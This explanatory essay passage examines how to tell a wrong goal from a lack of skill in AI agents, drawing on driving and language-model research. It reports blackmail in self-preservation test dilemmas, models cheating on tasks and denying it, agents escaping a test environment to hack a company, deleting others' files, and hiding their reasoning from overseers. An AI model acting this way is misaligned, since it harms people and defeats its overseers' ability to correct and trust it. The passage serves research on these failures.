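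Retraining the car briefly on the failed task tests whether it already had the skill. Shah and colleagues call a model capable of a task if engineers can tune it to do the task well faster than they could train a model from scratch. They diagnose goal misgeneralisation when a model is capable of the task but behaves as if it were pursuing a different goal. In Armstrong and colleagues' work on CoinRun, for example, their method produced two guesses about the true goal, and a person chose between them. After 100,000 further steps of training on the chosen goal, the agent collected the moved coin in 71.70 percent of levels. This further training was only a two-thousandth as long as the standard agent's training, which suggests that the agent already had much of the skill.

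Shah and colleagues' definition assumes that brief training reveals a skill instead of teaching one. Suppose a car enters a closed lane because its network recognises cones but reports a closure only when it is 90 percent sure, and engineers could quickly fix this by lowering the threshold to 50 percent. Under the definition, the car was already capable of avoiding the lane. Because its behaviour also fits the goal of reaching its destination quickly, the failure would count as a wrong goal, although the only fault was a badly set detector.

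*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) avoids retraining by testing the parts of a task separately. It uses each language model's performance on the subtasks to estimate how well the model could do the whole task, and treats any shortfall from that estimate as a failure to use its abilities towards the goal. Most of the models fell short. An investigator could likewise test whether a car recognises cones in still images and can take an exit on command. If the car passes both tests but drives into a closed lane, its skills seem sufficient. But combining those skills at freeway speed may take another skill that neither test measures.

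Langosco and colleagues proposed a statistical test that compares how probable an agent's path through a grid would be if the agent were heading for a particular square, with occasional errors, and if it were following a fixed rule with no goal. The calculated probability that the agent had a goal was above 99.9 percent for scripted paths that led reliably to the wrong square, and about 7 percent for paths that mostly wandered at random.

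The researchers could do this despite Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility proof because they supplied the missing assumptions. They allowed only squares in the grid as goals, and they assumed that an agent with a goal tries to reach it. These assumptions exclude the minimiser and the reward that gives a point for whatever the agent does. Nobody has a comparable list of everything a car might be aiming at, and Langosco and colleagues say that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in complex environments.

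Behavioural tests also need situations in which the agent can affect the outcome. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) points out that if a mouse cannot reach any cheese, walking at random serves the goal of getting cheese as well as any other behaviour does. Similarly, a car boxed in by traffic in a closed lane gives no evidence of whether it would leave if it could.

### Looking inside the network

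If behaviour alone can't distinguish a wrong aim from a lack of skill, investigators can try to read the agent's world model. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, did this with a language model that moved through small mazes towards a goal square. They trained a probe, a second network that reconstructs the maze from the language model's internal activity. On average, 57.9 percent of the model's wrong moves would have been right if the reconstructed maze had been the real one. This suggests that many of the errors came from an inaccurate internal map of the maze and not from a failure to pursue the goal.

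That figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because any inaccurate map will make some wrong moves look right by chance. Overall, about 87 percent of the model's moves were optimal for the real maze and 82.5 percent were optimal for the reconstructed one. The researchers think the rate is lower for the reconstructed maze partly because they reduced a blurred map to one position for the agent and one for the goal.

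Reading internal activity is also useful only if the network uses what the probe finds. When Arghal and colleagues moved the agent or the goal on the model's internal map by altering a single layer, its behaviour did not change until they altered every layer at once. The driving networks in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* provide better evidence of such use, because correcting a prediction inside them made their planned paths safer.

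Investigators who already know an agent's goals may be able to work out its world model without opening the network. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that accepts many different goals, each a sequence of up to n steps, and fails at most a share δ more often than the best possible agent. They give it a choice between two goals, and its choice reveals which it is more likely to achieve. By repeating this, they can recover the probability P of any event that follows an action, with an error of at most

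√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For n = 50 and δ = 0.1, the maximum error is 0.11 for an event with probability 0.5. For an event with probability 0.001, the maximum error is 0.0067, almost seven times the probability itself. An agent could therefore meet these conditions while treating the rare event as impossible, and driving systems most need a good world model for rare events.

A robotaxi also pursues much the same goal on every trip, so investigators cannot offer it a wide range of choices. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) illustrates the problem with a medical AI whose single goal is to make patients well and which chooses between two treatments. The paper constructs two world models that agree on every outcome observed so far. A doctor then gives all the patients a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Under one world model, the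 first treatment now works for 20 percent of patients and the second for 80 percent. Under the other, the figures are 80 and 40 percent. An observer who knows the AI's goal and has watched all its decisions still cannot predict which treatment it will choose.

### Two problems, but perhaps not two parts

People easily confuse two claims. One is that being unable to do something differs from aiming at something else. The other is that a trained network holds its skill in one part and its aim in another.

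The proof of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem depends on the claim about concepts, since a planner and a reward have to be different things before anyone can pair them in different ways. Measurements of language models also suggest that it is useful to distinguish aim from skill. *No More, No Less* (2026) tested whether agents working at a computer follow relevant hints in their surroundings and ignore unrelated instructions. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were about equally skilled, completing 73 and 70 percent of tasks on a standard benchmark, but they scored 23 and 72 percent on this test. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) compared how well 14 models identified what a user wanted done. On two sets of tasks, 39 percent of the variation between models was independent of their capability.

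Even these tests depend on what someone decides to count as skill. *No More, No Less* attributes the low scores mainly to a limited "ability to distinguish relevant from irrelevant directives", which one could also call a lack of skill.

The theorem does cast doubt on the claim about parts, or at least on any attempt to support it from behaviour, because one of the three explanations, a fixed policy with no separate aim, fits as well as the others. This does not prove that trained networks lack separable parts. Engineers can build some separation in, as Gigaflow's designers did by making the reward weights an input that they could change without retraining. The proof by Richens and colleagues shows that a sufficiently general policy contains the information in a world model, but not that this information is in a separate part. It may be spread through the same numbers that determine the agent's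 priorities.

CoinRun gives a reason to doubt that a network must have a single aim. Langosco and colleagues' agent had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward and guided the actor's training. The critic is the natural place to look for the agent's goal. Its estimates were highest at the wall at the end of the level, and the coin's presence made no measurable difference to them.

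The researchers then made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right, whereas an agent that shared the critic's goal would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. A single correct reward had produced two different wrong goals in the same agent. An investigator who had found only the critic's goal would have predicted the wrong behaviour in all of these cases.

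## Language models and the problem of stating human values

A language model can usually explain why a car should wait behind a stopped school bus, and most people would agree with the explanation. If the model can also judge outcomes about as well as a person can, it might supply much of the objective that Knox and colleagues found hard to write, and largely solve the problem that MIRI called value specification.

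### Barnett's argument

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI progress, made this case in 2023, when GPT-4 was the leading model. MIRI's researchers had often argued that nobody knew how to write a function that scores outcomes the way people do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, illustrated the difficulty with a wish. Someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be far from its centre, and the machine that grants the wish throws her out of the building. The wisher also wanted her alive and unhurt, but did not say so. Nate Soares used the enchanted broom from *Fantasia*, which is told to fill a cauldron and floods the room because its objective leaves out everything else Mickey Mouse cares about.

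Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 generally did what people meant, even when they worded a request badly, and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. Engineers could therefore describe an outcome to such a model, ask how good that outcome is, and use the answer as a score. Barnett's standard was the judgement of an ordinary person, because an ordinary person could have supplied everything the wish about the burning building left out.

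In Barnett's reading, MIRI had expected two hard problems, writing a function that captures human values and getting a machine to pursue it. Barnett thought MIRI's researchers should become somewhat more optimistic, because writing the function now looked much easier than they had suggested. Barnett did not argue that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that a machine would pursue the function once somebody had it.

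### Understanding, stating and acting

Yudkowsky and Soares replied that Barnett had misread them. They said they had always assumed that a very capable AI would understand what people want, since it could read about people and watch them. Yudkowsky wrote that he had held this view since 1996. They thought the hard part was making the AI care about what people want.

Barnett agreed that they had never doubted the machine would understand human values, but argued that a model can do something more useful, which is to report human judgements truthfully on request. A model understands human values if it can predict how people would judge an outcome. Engineers can't use that understanding alone, because the model might lie about its prediction or withhold it. Truthful reports give them a function they can use, but don't settle whether the model will act on those judgements.

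Models that say one thing and do another are easy to find. Nvidia's driving model, for example, sometimes explained one manoeuvre and planned another. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that five leading models cheated on cybersecurity tasks set by the UK's AI Security Institute, and that most of them would not admit it when asked. Those models failed at stating as well as acting, though perhaps only about themselves. A model may judge other people's cheating accurately and still deny its own, so the denials are a weaker objection to Barnett than they first appear.

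MIRI's own writing supports both sides. Its agenda had already made Yudkowsky's point about motives, but the agenda also called it implausible that anyone could write out people's intentions in machine-readable form, and proposed that machines learn values from data, as they learn to recognise cats. Language models have since learned a great deal about values from data. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues conceded that neither of them had expected AI to become so good at language so early.

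The dispute about the future matters more than the dispute about who said what. Soares wrote in 2022 that working out how to aim a very capable AI at anything at all is harder than working out where to aim it. On this view, even a perfect description of good outcomes is of little use until engineers can build a machine that reliably pursues those outcomes.

### When a planner searches for high scores

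Yudkowsky and others at MIRI also doubted that a judge which handles ordinary questions well would remain reliable under strong optimisation, when a planner searches a huge number of options for the one the judge scores highest. The top option is likely to be one the judge has overrated.

Suppose that in 1 of every 10,000 possible plans, the judge overlooks a serious harm and rates the plan above every good one. The probability that a search of n random plans includes at least one of these is

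1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n

| Plans searched | Chance that the top-rated plan is harmful |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | More than 99.99% |

Someone who checks the judge on 1,000 random plans will probably find nothing wrong, but a planner that searches 100,000 plans will almost certainly pick a harmful one. These numbers are invented. The Tartu cars showed the same effect on a small scale when they found a way past red lights that their reward barely penalised.

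Barnett thought it unreasonable to demand a judge better than a person, and noted that Yudkowsky had set no such standard in his story about the wish. People's judgement has rare blind spots too, and they mostly get by because they consider a handful of plans and choose a sensible one. An assistant that works the same way is much less exposed to the judge's errors. But training a model on a judge's scores is itself a long search over all the policies the training could produce. So whether Barnett's function is good enough depends on how hard anyone will optimise against it, and the two sides have not agreed on that.

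### A car's task and an assistant's

The driving cases apply only partly to language models. A robotaxi does one job. Its passengers choose the destination, and most of what people want from it stays the same from trip to trip, which is why a reward with nine terms worked as well as it did for Gigaflow's cars. The car acts only by steering, accelerating and braking. Companies can also compare its crashes per mile with those of human drivers.

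An assistant that works on a computer gets a new objective with every request, and most limits on how it may pursue that objective go unstated. Someone who asks it to free up disk space doesn't list the files that colleagues still need. The assistant can also write programs, send messages, and sometimes reach the program that checks its work, so it can improve its score in ways that a car on the road can't. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

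No list of penalties could cover everything an assistant might do, so its developers need something like Barnett's function far more than carmakers do. But the developers can change what an assistant aims at by writing a sentence, as long as the assistant follows it, whereas changing a learned driver's priorities usually means retraining it.

### Which generalises further

Soares argued in 2022 that if a model trained to behave well became much more capable and met situations unlike any in its training, its skills would carry over but its good behaviour would not. Soares calls the moment when this happens a "sharp left turn", and thinks capabilities generalise further than alignment because the world corrects errors in capabilities but not errors in alignment.

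Many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to reason accurately. A car that wrongly predicts a cyclist's path gets the correct answer a second later, whatever its aim. Soares compares good reasoning to a well that a system can slide into from many starting points. Good reasoning serves any aim equally well, and nothing comparable pulls the system's aim towards what people want, so the aim is a free parameter. Soares also expects good reasoning to undo some of the training. A model may have learned to let its operators shut it down, but once it plans well enough, it can work out that shutdown would prevent it from achieving almost anything else.

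Soares's main evidence is human evolution, which produced one species far more capable than its ancestors but with no wish to maximise its genetic fitness. Soares also said in advance that good answers to moral questions would be weak evidence against the argument. Chimpanzees follow human cues more easily than squirrels do, but this doesn't make a more intelligent chimpanzee any more likely to replace its hunger with calculations about fitness. Soares admits that this makes the theory awkward to test, since people who doubt it now may not see convincing evidence until it is too late.

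Critics argue that alignment can generalise further than capabilities, because developers have much better tools than evolution had. Evolution could attach rewards only to crude signals, such as a sweet taste. A language model already has concepts of harm and honesty when developers start to train its conduct, and developers can describe what they want in many pages of ordinary language. If training ties the model's conduct to its concept of harm, it will behave better as it gets better at recognising harm in unfamiliar situations. Some critics also expect capabilities to grow in small steps, which would let developers correct each generation of models before building the next.

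Much depends on whether training ties a model's conduct to the concept of harm or to something that merely accompanied harm in the training examples. The latter would be goal misgeneralisation. Defenders of Soares's view add that observations of the models available in early 2025 could not settle the question. They worry about an AI that keeps learning by itself for long periods, revising its concepts and discovering new options without new training from people. Humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons in this way with roughly the same brains.

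In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub (2025), calls most current language models pretty well aligned. Hubinger would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would ideally want over what a median human would, but remains very worried about future models.

### Advice that changed a model's own behaviour

Experiments on Claude, Anthropic's language model, show how far alignment training carried over in models from 2025. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used three fictional dilemmas in which a model working as an agent can protect itself or its goal by doing something clearly wrong. In one, the model learns from a company's emails that an employee is about to wipe it and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. The other two let it sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved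 in 22 percent of runs on average.

Models that chose blackmail often understood what they were doing. One noted that "using personal information as leverage could be considered blackmail" but went ahead, reasoning that its main goal was more important. It was also able to find the useful email and see how to use it, so the failure looks much more like a wrong aim than a lack of skill.

Kutasov and colleagues then trained copies of the model on different sets of examples. A token is a word or part of a word.

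| Training examples | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Refusals in very similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals that also reason about ethics | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | About 1% |

Examples of the right action in nearly the same situation reduced misbehaviour by only about a third. Examples that gave the reasons reduced it far more. The most surprising result is in the last row. In those examples the model only advised people in chat and never had to act, yet they changed what it did as an agent with its own survival at stake.

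Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader automated audit, in which the model trained on advice did best overall. Training on dilemmas close to the test had lowered the test score without a matching improvement in the audit. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such dilemmas, and its blackmail rate was near zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model to get the newer training, so the low blackmail rate alone did not show that the problem was solved.

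It is less clear which part of the model the training repaired. Anthropic's earlier safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chat, without the tools that an agent uses. Kutasov and colleagues think the model fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, treating the dilemma as the start of a dramatic story and behaving as AIs in such stories tend to. Two results fit this explanation. In one of the dilemmas, the model misbehaved more when the AI had a name other than Claude. In a separate experiment, training on stories about AIs that behave well and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

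If this is right, the fault lay partly in the model's expectations about how an AI behaves, which are normally part of a world model. A language model starts out as a predictor of text, so its aims can depend on its predictions about the character it is playing. Here, changing a prediction seems to have changed the aim, whereas the repair test assumes that engineers can fix the world model without changing the objective.

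The experiment gives Barnett some support. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the advice that Kutasov and colleagues used to train it, then rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent. The model's considered judgement was evidently better than its conduct, and Anthropic could use that judgement to improve the conduct. Kutasov and colleagues also tried choosing training examples by the scores of a preference model, a network Anthropic had trained to rate a model's answers, but this worked even worse than keeping the examples in which the assistant had refused, probably because the preference model was poor at judging how an agent should behave.

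The results favour the critics in the dispute over generalisation, as long as capability stays the same. They don't test Soares's prediction about what happens after capability jumps. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) come slightly closer to testing it in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents devise training methods against ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery, and the best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But each larger model had to be trained with the method, so their findings don't show that a good aim survives as a model grows.

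### A less hopeful report from the same company

Seven months after the Claude experiments, another Anthropic team, which studies what happens inside models, gave a bleaker account. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update sets out the team's plans and draws on its experience rather than a controlled experiment, so it can't show how often training fails to generalise or whether the failures come from methods like the weaker ones Kutasov and colleagues tried. The two accounts are compatible, since training on refusals alone also generalised poorly in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments.

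Lindsey mentions serious recent cases in which Claude and other systems attacked real people's computers or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators of such cases want to know what the model was thinking, but Lindsey warns that this is getting harder to learn from what the model writes. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. In the blackmail test, the model wrote a remark showing that it had recognised the blackmail. If a more capable model behaved the same way but wrote nothing, an investigator would know as little about its reasons as a bystander knows about a passing robotaxi's. Lindsey's team therefore wants to inspect the model's internal activity directly.

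### Capable models that cheat

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the design. Each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. The table gives some of the results for 20 models, from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and InternetUA.

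| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

All of these models are capable, yet the highest cheating rate is almost 80 times the lowest, which suggests that a model's skill does not determine how it will behave. But the rates reflect skill as well as aim, because a model that can do a task honestly has less reason to cheat. Suppose two models both cheat on 80 percent of the tasks they can't otherwise finish. If 1 percent of the tasks are too hard for one model and 78.5 percent are too hard for the other, their cheating rates will be 0.8 and 62.8 percent, although they are equally willing to cheat. Skill is unlikely to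 differ that much on ordinary tasks, but a smaller difference could still explain part of the gap. Gray Swan could check by comparing models only on tasks that each had shown it could do honestly.

Some of the cheating may also be carelessness. In one case that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and finished without filing a report. As with a car in a closed lane, the deletion alone doesn't show whether the agent failed to notice that the file was in use or noticed and deleted it anyway for the space.

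Cheating can also be hard to detect. Efroni (2026) warns in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that both people and AI judges can be unreliable at spotting it, and therefore plants loopholes in tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one.

One way to test whether an agent has simply misunderstood its task is to tell it what it may not do. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, did this with 22 models on cybersecurity tasks. The instructions greatly reduced cheating overall, which shows that many agents could work within the rules, or at least refrain from cheating, once told what the rules were. That part of the problem resembles a missing term in a reward function. Some models went on cheating under the strictest instructions, and a few cheated more. Those models either did not apply the rule to what they were doing or gave it too little weight.

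A low cheating rate in one setting doesn't guarantee a low rate in another. Vaid (2026) studied teams of AI agents and found that agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94 percent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. Seeing a cheat teaches an agent how to do it, so part of this increase could be new skill. Vaid then gave agents a different problem with no teammates' work to copy. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen no earlier work. The example had changed either what the agents were willing to do or what they believed was allowed, and both changes would produce the same rate.
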